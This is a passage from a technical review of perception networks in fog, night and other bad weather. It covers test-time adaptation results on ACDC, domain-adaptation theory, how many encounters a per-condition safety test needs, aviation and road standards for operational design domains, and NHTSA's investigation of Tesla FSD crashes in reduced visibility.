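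| ExPaMoE | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 45.6% |

ExPaMoE and CoTICA both averaged 62.9% over the three rounds, 6.2 points above the source-only model. (Zhao and colleagues report 61.9% in their text, but their round scores average 62.9%.) The gains were smaller at night. In the third round, ExPaMoE scored above the source-only model by 8.5 points in rain, 7.4 in snow and 5.3 at night, while CoTICA gained 4.1 at night. Both still scored about 20 points lower at night than in any other condition.

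*Hybrid-TTA* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain at night. Its method trains the whole network when student and teacher start to disagree, which it takes as a sign that the weather has changed. Otherwise, it trains only small inserted modules with 0.1% of the parameters. It also hides parts of each image and trains the network to reconstruct them. Its night score rose from 44.5% in the first round to 49.5% in the tenth, but in fog it finished less than a point above the source-only model.

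These scores are far below Rein's 77.6% overall and 70.6% at night. The images and input resolution differ, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of 20 points or more at night. Changing the pretrained backbone seems to have raised scores more than any of these ways of adapting an older one. Maharana and colleagues list adapting foundation models as future work.

### Why TENT gets worse

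Over ten rounds TENT's average score falls to 47.8%, and its night score to 29.8%. Wang, Fink and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to SegFormer's design. It has only one batch normalisation layer, whereas TENT was built for networks with many. SegFormer's other normalisation layers work on one image at a time.

This explains the missing benefit, but not the decline. Lee, Jung and colleagues ran ten rounds on DeepLabv3+, a network with many batch normalisation layers, using four artificial effects from Cityscapes-C (brightness, fog, frost and snow). The table gives the average mIoU over the four. "New statistics" means recalculating the mean and standard deviation from the incoming images without any training.

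| DeepLabv3+ | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| New statistics | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| TENT | 54.6% | 49.6% | 37.4% | 29.9% |

In the first round TENT beat the source-only model by 17 points, 16 of which came from new statistics alone. Minimising entropy added the other point, then lowered the score by 25 points over the next nine rounds. On SegFormer, new statistics lower the ACDC average from 56.7% to 52.0%, so TENT has no initial gain and falls below the source-only model almost at once.

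Two other results support this. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested TENT on small damaged photographs, using a network that did benefit from new statistics. On the last of 15 kinds of damage, TENT's error rate reached 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for the unadapted network. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023), Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues ran TENT on ACDC with a DeepLabv3+ built on ResNet-18, a small backbone with batch normalisation. It scored 14.7% when it adapted without a break and 17.1% when reset to its original parameters at each change of condition. Both scores are very low, and without a score for the unadapted network it isn't clear whether even the reset version helped. But the difference between them shows that harm from adapting to earlier conditions carries over into later ones.

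The cause is *error accumulation*, the same feedback as confirmation bias in offline self-training, except that TENT has no labelled source images to correct the drift.

CoTTA's safeguards also depend on starting with a reasonably accurate network. Lee, Jung and colleagues tested a network trained on computer-game images, which scored 37.7% on ACDC without adaptation. CoTTA lowered its average score to 35.8% over three rounds, with the score falling in each round. CoTICA raised the average by 1.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the stronger network trained on Cityscapes.

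### Limits of the benchmark

The repeated images exaggerate the later gains. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network sees each target image only once, but their test shows each one three times. An improvement in the second or third round may be partly memory of those streets. In the first round, the four best methods gained 3.2 to 4.2 points on the night images, and more than half of Hybrid-TTA's 9.2-point gain at night came later. Repetition still helps show whether a method gets worse over time, which is why Wang, Fink and colleagues chose it.

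It shows this only over a short time, since the ten rounds contain 16,000 images, which a camera running at 30 frames a second records in about nine minutes. A method whose performance stays level for 16,000 updates has passed a harder test than TENT did, but a commuter's car that learned from every frame would exceed that number on the first morning.

The weather also changes unrealistically fast, from fog to night between one image and the next. An abrupt change is difficult for a network that has just adapted to something else, but it is easy to detect, which favours methods that look for changes. *SHIFT*, a simulated driving dataset, has gradual transitions from day to night and from clear weather to fog or rain. On this dataset, Lee, Jung and colleagues found that CoTICA scored 51.3%, CoTTA 50.8% and the source-only model 49.4%. CoTICA's gain of 1.9 points over the source-only model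 is less than a third of its gain on ACDC. Even with gradual change, TENT scored slightly below the source-only model in the transitions to night and to fog.

Low resolution weakens the baseline. The networks receive images of 960 × 540 pixels, a quarter of the pixels in ACDC's originals. Offline, HRDA's full-resolution view added 12.6 points, twice the gain from the best of these adaptation methods. A developer with computing time to spare might do better by running an unadapted network on full-resolution images.

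Slow processing makes this trade-off worse. On a workstation graphics card, Park and colleagues measured about 8 images a second for the unadapted SegFormer, 2 for Hybrid-TTA and 0.1 for CoTTA. A car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in the 10 seconds CoTTA takes to process one image. Without the resized copies, CoTTA processed 0.56 images a second, but its gain over the source-only model shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7.

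The loop never returns to clear weather, so its scores don't measure whether a car that has adapted to a night of snow still drives well the next sunny afternoon. Niloy and colleagues tested this on small photographs instead of street scenes, checking the network on undamaged images after each kind of damage. TENT's accuracy fell steadily, and CoTTA's also fell, but much less.

### Approving a model that changes itself

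To show that a perception network is safe, a manufacturer tests it on labelled images and keeps the tested parameters in every car. If the network adapts in use, its parameters change with each update, and the test result no longer applies to the network in the car. Maharana and colleagues write that a drifting network loses the generalisation that the original "was validated to have before deployment". Two cars of the same model would also end up with different parameters if one spent the winter in Tromsø and the other in Seville. Each version would need its own labelled test images in every condition, and the network would have changed again by the time someone had labelled them.

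One reasonable approach is to approve the procedure instead of the parameters, by testing the starting network together with its update rule on many sequences of weather. The result, however, depends on the order and length of the sequences. On the ACDC loop, TENT matched the source-only model in the first round, so a test that ended there would have shown no harm. With DeepLabv3+, a test of the same length would have recorded a gain of 17 points for a method that ended 7 points below no adaptation.

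The car also can't be relied on to notice the failure. TENT lowers the entropy of its predictions even as it drifts, so a monitor of the network's confidence would register an improvement. Running a frozen copy of the original network alongside is a better safeguard, because the system can compare against it and return to it. Niloy and colleagues use a frozen copy to detect a change of condition and then reset the adapted network, which raised TENT's ACDC score from 14.7% to 17.0%, almost as high as resetting with perfect knowledge of the changes. Resetting limits how long an error can build up, but sets no limit on how bad the network can become before the next reset. If the system resets only when the weather changes, a car in a week of fog would keep adapting for the whole week.

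A manufacturer could also collect unlabelled images from its cars, adapt one network offline, test it and release it with fixed parameters. The cars would then not have the immediate response to unfamiliar weather that motivates test-time adaptation. In the published ACDC results, that response adds about 6 points at best, from a starting score well below what a frozen foundation backbone reaches. A network with a frozen backbone also stays the same between testing and use on the road.

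## Testing each condition separately

A manufacturer that keeps a network's parameters fixed can test the same network it sells, but the test images need labels. If the manufacturer could calculate the network's error in fog from its error on clear days and a large set of unlabelled foggy images, it would save a lot of labelling work. A theorem about domain shift shows why such a calculation is always incomplete.

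### The term that needs target labels

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the theorem for classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch of the picture is pavement. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), numerous adaptation methods use it as their theoretical background. In simplified notation it reads:

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D + λ

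Here h is the trained network, and e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the shares of source and target images it gets wrong. The other two terms depend on the family of networks h belongs to, for example all networks with the same layout but different parameters.

- D, the *divergence*, compares how often networks disagree. Any two networks in the family disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. D is the largest difference between those shares that any pair produces. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)
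- λ, the *joint error*, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single network in the family achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the network that achieves the lowest total.

1. When h is wrong about a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two networks disagree. So e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus the share of target images on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on at most D more of the target images than of the source images.
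3. When they disagree about a source image, at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree on at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*) of the source images.

Adding these up gives e_S(h) + D + e_S(h*) + e_T(h*), and the last two terms together are λ.

A manufacturer can measure e_S(h) on labelled clear images. It can also estimate D from unlabelled foggy images, because checking whether two networks disagree doesn't require the right answer. But λ depends on the right answers in the target domain. Suppose each network in a very simple family classifies every patch darker than its own threshold as road and the rest as pavement. In summer the roads are dark and the pavements pale, so a threshold in between makes no mistakes. The winter photographs contain the same mixture of dark and pale patches, so D is 0. If the roads are still dark and the pavements still pale, λ is 0. But if salt has dried white on three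 roads in ten and meltwater has darkened three pavements in ten, λ is 0.3, because a threshold that works in summer gets 30% of the winter patches wrong and no other threshold has a lower combined error across the two seasons. The unlabelled photographs are the same in both cases, so the manufacturer can't use them to determine which has happened.

For large networks, the theorem gives no useful bound. A family flexible enough to distinguish day from night contains two networks that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image. D is then 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error at night is at most 100%. A less flexible family lowers D, but it may contain no network that works well in both conditions, in which case λ is higher.

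Adversarial adaptation tries to reduce D by making the two domains look alike inside the network. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* cites a measurement in which the joint error was much higher on features learned this way than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. The training had presumably discarded differences between classes as well as between domains. That would help explain why most of the methods tried on ACDC in 2021 made the network worse.

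Later theorems still depend on how the target images should be labelled. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces λ with the smaller of two errors, that of the source domain's correct labelling rule in the target domain and that of the target's rule in the source domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a meaningful bound needs one term for the difference between the images and another for the difference between the labelling rules. Computing λ itself means searching the family for the network with the lowest error on both domains, as *Multi-Source to Multi-Target Decentralized Federated Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out, and the search needs labels from both. A tester who has labelled foggy images can measure the network's error on them directly, without the theorem.

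### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a car approaches pedestrians in the conditions below. Each pedestrian counts as one *encounter*, and each encounter belongs to only one condition. A miss means the detector did not find the pedestrian in time for the car to brake. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Encounters out of 3,000 | Expected misses |
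|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 2% | 2,400 | 48 |
| Rain | 10% | 5% | 300 | 15 |
| Night | 9% | 8% | 270 | 22 |
| Fog | 1% | 30% | 30 | 9 |
| All | 100% | 3.1% | 3,000 | 94 |

The average miss rate of 3.1% does not show that the detector misses three in ten pedestrians in fog. The average can even improve while detection in fog gets worse. If an update cut the miss rate on clear days from 2% to 1.5% but doubled it in fog to 60%, the average would fall to 3.0%.

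Reporting each condition separately exposes the problem, but the fog figure then rests on 30 encounters. That is enough to catch a gross failure. With nine misses in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 15% to 49%, which is bad at either end. It is far too few to show that a detector is good. A detector with miss rate p gets through n independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 30 this probability drops to 5% at p = 9.5%, so a perfect record over 30 encounters shows only, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 9.5%. The same formula gives the number of encounters without a miss that a stricter claim needs:

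| Claim, at 95% confidence | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test that allows no misses can fail a detector that meets the requirement. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A sensible plan for the 1% claim therefore allows one or two misses and uses more encounters, 473 for one miss and 628 for two.

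The published benchmarks fall well short of these numbers for some classes. YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks in ACDC's night images, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 8% to 45%. That interval assumes the 22 trucks are independent, and would probably be wider if they aren't. The calculation also needs counts of successes and failures, which average precision doesn't provide, so a tester has to fix the confidence threshold first and count the misses at that threshold.

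### Frames that repeat each other

The formula assumes independent trials, but video frames from the same encounter are not independent. If a pedestrian is in view for four seconds, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 120 pictures of the same person in the same fog. Thirty such encounters produce 3,600 frames. A tester who counted each frame as a separate trial and saw no misses would claim a miss rate below 0.08%, when the 30 encounters only support a claim of below 9.5%.

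Survey statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*. If observations come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have correlation ρ, then n observations count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.9, the 120 frames of one pedestrian count as about 1.1 independent observations.

Encounters recorded on the same evening are also correlated, because they share the same fog, roads and lens. Suppose a team records 300 foggy encounters over ten evenings, 30 on each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within an evening. These are statistically equivalent to about 77 independent encounters, so if the system misses no one, the team can conclude only that its miss rate is below 3.8%, rather than below 1%. If the team records all 300 on a single evening, they are equivalent to fewer than ten. Recording on more evenings and in more places therefore tightens this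 bound more than filming for longer.

Synthetic images have the same weakness. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) discusses how many views of each runway to generate for LARD. With thousands of images per runway, many would show nearly the same position and the network might overfit, while a few dozen might include no extreme positions. The paper leaves the right number open. For a test set, the number of different runways probably matters more than the number of images.

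### Thick fog, thin fog and fog at night

"Fog" also covers a wide range of conditions. A car 50 m away keeps 86% of its contrast at a visibility of 1,000 m but only 5% at a visibility of 50 m, and the lidar detector of Bijelic and colleagues scored less than half as well in dense fog as in light fog. The 30% miss rate in the example might therefore combine a 20% miss rate in light fog, which makes up 0.8% of all encounters, with a 70% miss rate in dense fog, which makes up 0.2%. The 3,000 encounters would then include only six in dense fog, and even if the detector missed none of them, that would show only that its miss rate in dense fog is below 39%.

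A single fog score depends on the mix of visibilities in the test data, so two teams can test the same detector honestly and get very different figures. Stating the visibility in metres would fix this, and stating rain in millimetres per hour and light in lux could do the same for other conditions. ACDC's labels give only the kind of weather.

Conditions also occur together, and testing a detector in daytime rain and on dry roads at night does not measure how well it works in rain at night, when headlights and shop windows reflect off the wet road. Four kinds of weather (clear, rain, snow and fog), three of light (day, twilight and night), two seasons (trees bare or in leaf) and two kinds of road (urban and rural) make 48 combinations. At 299 encounters each, showing a miss rate below 1% in all of them takes 14,352 encounters without a miss. By chance, a detector with a true miss rate of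 0.1% everywhere would fail in about 12 of the 48 on average, and one with a true rate of exactly 1% everywhere would pass in two or three. A manufacturer that released the second detector only in the combinations it passed would therefore be releasing it where its miss rate is not below 1%.

Rare conditions make the data hard to collect. Twelve of the 48 combinations are foggy and together need 3,588 encounters. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, a fleet that recorded only what it met in ordinary driving would need about 359,000 encounters to collect them, even if the foggy ones were spread evenly over the twelve combinations. Testers therefore have to seek out fog or produce it on a track or in a simulator. Simulated encounters are weaker evidence than real ones, because scores in synthetic fog were poor predictors of scores in real fog.

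Some combinations can be dropped. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set out a procedure for this at the German Aerospace Center:

1. Merge parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation, after checking that the merger hides no dangerous difference.
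2. Find out which parameters depend on one another, and whether the dependence is a law of physics or only a statistical tendency.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or have no bearing on safety.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with narrower ones where the parameter is more critical.
5. Check whether the tests include at least one case in every remaining combination of bins. If not, list the empty ones, run tests there and check again.

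They would remove merely improbable combinations only if the certifying authority agreed. In the example above, six combinations put snow on trees in full leaf, which is rare but happens in an early October storm. Deleting them would therefore need that agreement, and would cut only 1,794 of the 14,352 encounters.

Stefani and colleagues applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, a system that warns pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The grid for four of its variables (relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds and the time to closest approach) has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 cells, or about 6.1 million, about three times the 1.97 million recorded states in their database. They report that the procedure cut the space they had to verify by roughly 60% and kept every combination that matters for safety.

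None of the VerticalCAS variables describes weather or a camera image, and the procedure would be awkward to apply to either. It handles quantities that can be ordered, and Stefani and colleagues leave out purely categorical parameters. Time of day can be expressed as a light level, but the difference between a wet lens and a frosted one is hard to express as a quantity.

The coverage rule also requires very little, since it counts a combination of bins as covered after one success. At 95% confidence, one success shows only that the miss rate there is below 95%. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. The rule identifies untested combinations, and the sample-size calculation then gives the number of tests each one needs.

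### Weighting by exposure

With a limited budget, a test set can't both match the conditions of everyday driving and contain enough of each condition to measure performance in it. Stefani and colleagues contrast their work with that of Cotroneo and colleagues, who draw test inputs according to how often each kind occurs in use. This suits a tester who wants average performance, but in the example it again yields 30 foggy encounters in 3,000.

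It costs little to do it the other way round. If the tester collects 750 encounters in each of the four conditions and then multiplies each miss rate by that condition's share of real driving, the expected result is the same 3.1%. The *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error, compares the two plans:

| 3,000 encounters | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the fog miss rate |
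|---|---|---|
| In everyday proportions | 0.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 750 in each condition | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |

The average becomes slightly less certain and the fog figure about five times more certain. The weights can also change afterwards without new tests. In a region where 5% of encounters happen in fog and 76% on clear days, the same detector would miss 4.2% of pedestrians overall. This estimate holds only if the fog there resembles the fog in the test. The separate miss rates should appear beside the average in any case, because a pedestrian crossing the road in fog faces the 30% miss rate, however rare fog is.

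### Deriving a dataset from an operating domain

Testers choose which conditions to test by starting from the operational design domain (ODD). Cappi and colleagues did this for runway detection. They began with the ranges of distance, descent angle, sideways offset, pitch, roll and yaw that make up a normal approach, then projected these onto the camera image to find where the runway can appear, how large and at what slant.

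Next, Cappi and colleagues asked experts which features people use to recognize a runway, and sorted the answers by how much a network should depend on them. The runway's four-sided shape and main painted markings are essential. The control tower and tyre marks help, but the network has to cope without them. The colours of the surrounding vegetation, which change with the season, should make no difference. If an analysis of the network's decisions shows that it relies on these colours, Cappi and colleagues treat this as a bias to remove by changing the training data or retraining. This tests for a seasonal effect without winter recordings, but it is only as reliable as the methods for finding out what a network relies on.

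Finally they wrote requirements for the data, following the draft aviation standard ED-324. Cappi and colleagues select four:

- *Source suitability*: the source of the images, such as a simulator, has to be appropriate for the purpose.
- *Completeness*: the images have to cover the ODD according to stated criteria.
- *Representativeness*: they have to cover the full range of every parameter, in the specified proportions.
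- *Accuracy*: the labels have to be right and unambiguous.

An ODD might include mist and full sun, which translate into a range of contrast and brightness that the images have to cover. The proportion of images in each condition can depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. Contrast and brightness do not measure other effects of weather, such as snow covering a threshold marking or a drop on the lens.

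Cappi and colleagues did not have to do this for their own dataset. Google Earth Studio, their source of images, can't simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider these limits critical and narrowed the ODD to match, so LARD's main task assumes clear daylight. They are open about this, and a later extension with Microsoft Flight Simulator removes the need for the restriction. Still, a dataset can be complete for an ODD this narrow, so a system could satisfy a completeness requirement without anyone testing it in fog.

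Cappi and colleagues' checks of the other properties still relied partly on judgement. They plotted where the aircraft and runways lay in the training and test images and judged that the two sets roughly matched. This comparison assumes that the test set represents the operational design domain (ODD), which is part of what needs proving. The plots also showed that few images were taken very close to the runway, and that the runway sits slightly too far to the lower right in the real photographs, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpits. The researchers leave open how well synthetic images represent real ones.

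### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to requiring tests in every condition. Under objective DM-08 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the agency expects an applicant's test data to reach every part of the ODD and to be sufficiently complete and representative. Stefani and colleagues, who quote this passage, note that there is no settled way yet to demonstrate this. The concept paper suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes to examine how densely the data fill them and how stable the network is. A joint report by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace also checks that each box contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the report doesn't specify the size of the boxes, and its case study judged the result by eye.

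*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) reports that EASA specifies properties of an operational design domain (ODD) but gives developers no format or method for writing one. An applicant could therefore treat "fog" as one category or as ten. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports an ODD for an airborne collision-avoidance system that is more detailed than other ODDs for the same use. The same test data would cover a smaller share of a domain described in finer detail.

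EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 of its non-binding concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the proposal's opening chapters, explains that the declared operating conditions stand in for traceability, because nobody can trace a learned system's outputs to written rules or check every possible input. The summary also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real data. These would be a natural way to collect data on rare weather if the system doesn't act on its outputs.

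EASA is developing the binding rules separately. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the individual fields of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-independent. Rules this general are unlikely to include a detection rate for fog, so any such number would have to come from the later, more specific rules or from the applicant.

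ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, is the industry's proposed standard for building such systems. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International have worked on it in a joint committee since 2019. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as it stood in August 2025. The draft covers only networks that learn offline from labelled data and don't change in service, which excludes test-time adaptation. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C. The highest level, A, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. A camera system that lands an aircraft in fog without a backup would presumably rank above C, so the first issue could not be used for it.

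The committee's approach starts with performance thresholds for the whole system and derives the network's requirements from them. The thresholds therefore depend on the aircraft and its safety assessment. This is reasonable, because a 5% miss rate may be harmless in an aid that a pilot checks and unacceptable in one that nobody checks. However, it leaves the applicant and the authority to agree on a figure for each condition.

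The standard has also been slow to appear. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. At the end of July 2026, the working group's page at EUROCAE showed a draft with a target date of 30 June.

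### What road standards ask for

For cars, ISO 34503 sets out how to define an operational design domain (ODD). Cappi and colleagues describe how it distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions that a system may meet. These conditions are wider than the ODD, and nobody can specify them fully. The designer has to bring the ODD as close to them as possible and make sure the system switches off outside it. If the ODD excludes dense fog, recognizing dense fog becomes another function to test in each condition, with its own miss rate.

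ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which means hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that fails to reveal a pedestrian in glare. Cappi and colleagues note that it builds the ODD concept into its approach to safety. They report that neither standard sets a numerical target for any kind of weather. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, is less likely to set one, because it has to cover every AI component in a car and not only those that depend on weather.

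The American braking standard FMVSS 127 sets numerical requirements by condition, but only for daylight and darkness. The aviation guidance covers the whole operational design domain (ODD) but does not specify numbers.

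## Crashes and investigations involving deployed vehicles

Cars with learned perception already carry people through fog, glare and darkness. The most detailed official record of their performance in these conditions concerns Tesla's *Full Self-Driving* (FSD), a Level 2 driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now uses only cameras.

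### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires carmakers to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. On 17 October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system because four of these reports described similar events. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each Tesla had FSD switched on when it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved an injury. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports that the death occurred in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

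On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and six more incidents to examine. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

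In the 2024 document, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. The 2026 document narrows it to a failure of the *degradation detection system*, the software that should recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The newer wording is easier to test. Missing a car is not always a software fault, because no camera can see one through thick enough dust, but failing to detect the dust may be a fault.

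In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Because there were only nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share affected is wide, from 7% to 70%. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

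The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting also receives nothing if a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the data may miss some of the worst crashes.

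Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone. He wrote that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar, and that ordinary radar made perception worse. Electrek objects that high-resolution radars are now widely available. The fusion experiments by Bijelic and colleagues give some support to the general point that an added sensor can make perception worse. However, the sensor that misled their simple fusion system in dense fog was lidar, not radar, and their adaptive system beat the camera alone.

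### The investigation since March 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The inquiry covers only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne particles or light shining into the cameras. The letter says that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. The investigation therefore leaves out much night driving, when detectors lost the most accuracy on recorded drives.

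Several requests ask for what a tester would want to know:

- the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare;
- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test the warning software;
- the warning software's counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms;
- the miles driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024.

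The last request does not ask for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate in fog.

NHTSA also wants the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether public claims, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", match what the system can do.

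Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes and the radar document. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, about a crash on 13 October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis. According to Electrek, this stage usually takes up to 18 months, so it could run until September 2027. The public may learn little from Tesla's answers. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page, and nearly all were fully redacted or were requests for redaction.

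### Comparing crashes by light and weather

An investigation starts from crashes, so it cannot show how often a system gets through fog safely. Researchers try to fill this gap with statistical comparisons to human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In a matched case-control design, researchers pair crashes that happened in similar circumstances and check which features are more common in one group. Crashes of automated vehicles were generally less likely than those of human-driven vehicles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the exceptions were at dawn and dusk, when they were 5.25 times as frequent, and during turns, when they were 1.98 times as frequent.

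The figure for dawn and dusk could reflect when automated cars drive rather than how well their cameras work in low light. Suppose that automated cars drive 1% of all miles by day but 5% at dusk, perhaps because demand for rides peaks then, and that every car has the same crash risk per mile. The odds that a crashed car is automated would be 5.2 times as high at dusk. Only data on mileage by time of day could rule this out. Most image networks also do worse at night than at dusk, so if darkness were the cause, the figure for night should be even higher. A low sun is another possible cause, but the comparison cannot test it.

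An older comparison, *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity*, shows how misleading the counts can be. It sorts San Francisco crashes by whether the car was in autonomous or conventional mode:

| Circumstances | Autonomous mode (96 crashes) | Conventional mode (84 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 54 | 5 |
| Night | 36 | 15 |
| Rain | 3 | 3 |
| Fog or poor visibility | 2 | 0 |

The odds that a crash happened in the dark were 20 times higher in autonomous mode (first row), while the odds that it happened at night were 2.8 times higher (second row). These figures should be close, so whoever filled in or coded the forms must have used "dark" and "night" inconsistently. Operators may also have used autonomous mode more after sunset. The rain and fog counts are too small to support any conclusion.

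More recent data cover more crashes but still lack the share of miles driven in rain. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) describes 1,477 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, of which 62% happened in daylight, 81% in clear weather and 54 (3.7%) in rain. If 2% of the miles were in rain, the crash rate in rain was about 1.9 times the rate in other weather. If 8% were, the rate in rain was less than half that in other weather. The automated car was most often stopped or parked before the crash, and a collision in which another driver hits a stationary car is weak evidence about that car's perception.

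In *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of social-media videos of crashes and near misses, cars with driver assistance were more often at fault in rain and snow, on wet or icy roads and on unlit roads at night than in good conditions. This fits the evidence from recorded drives, but people also lose control on ice, and the comparison has no similar figures for unassisted cars. The sample also depends on which videos people choose to post.

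Crash rates per mile are available for whole fleets. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison in which Waymo's robotaxis, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. This is good evidence about average driving in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, but it includes no separate rate for fog or heavy rain.

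Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées* reports that Tesla, in European figures published in September 2026, claimed a crash rate 4.1 times lower with FSD than with manual driving over 100 million km. The figures are split between motorways and other roads but not by weather, and no independent auditor has checked them.

### Drivers, planners and missing details

Crash counts for driver assistance reflect both the driver and the software. If the camera misses a car in glare, the failure goes uncounted when the driver brakes in time but may cause a crash when the driver is looking at a phone. In *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, media reports mentioned distraction in 28.7% of crashes involving partly automated cars and 9.8% of other crashes. Journalists may be quicker to mention distraction when a car has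 such a system, but the difference is large.

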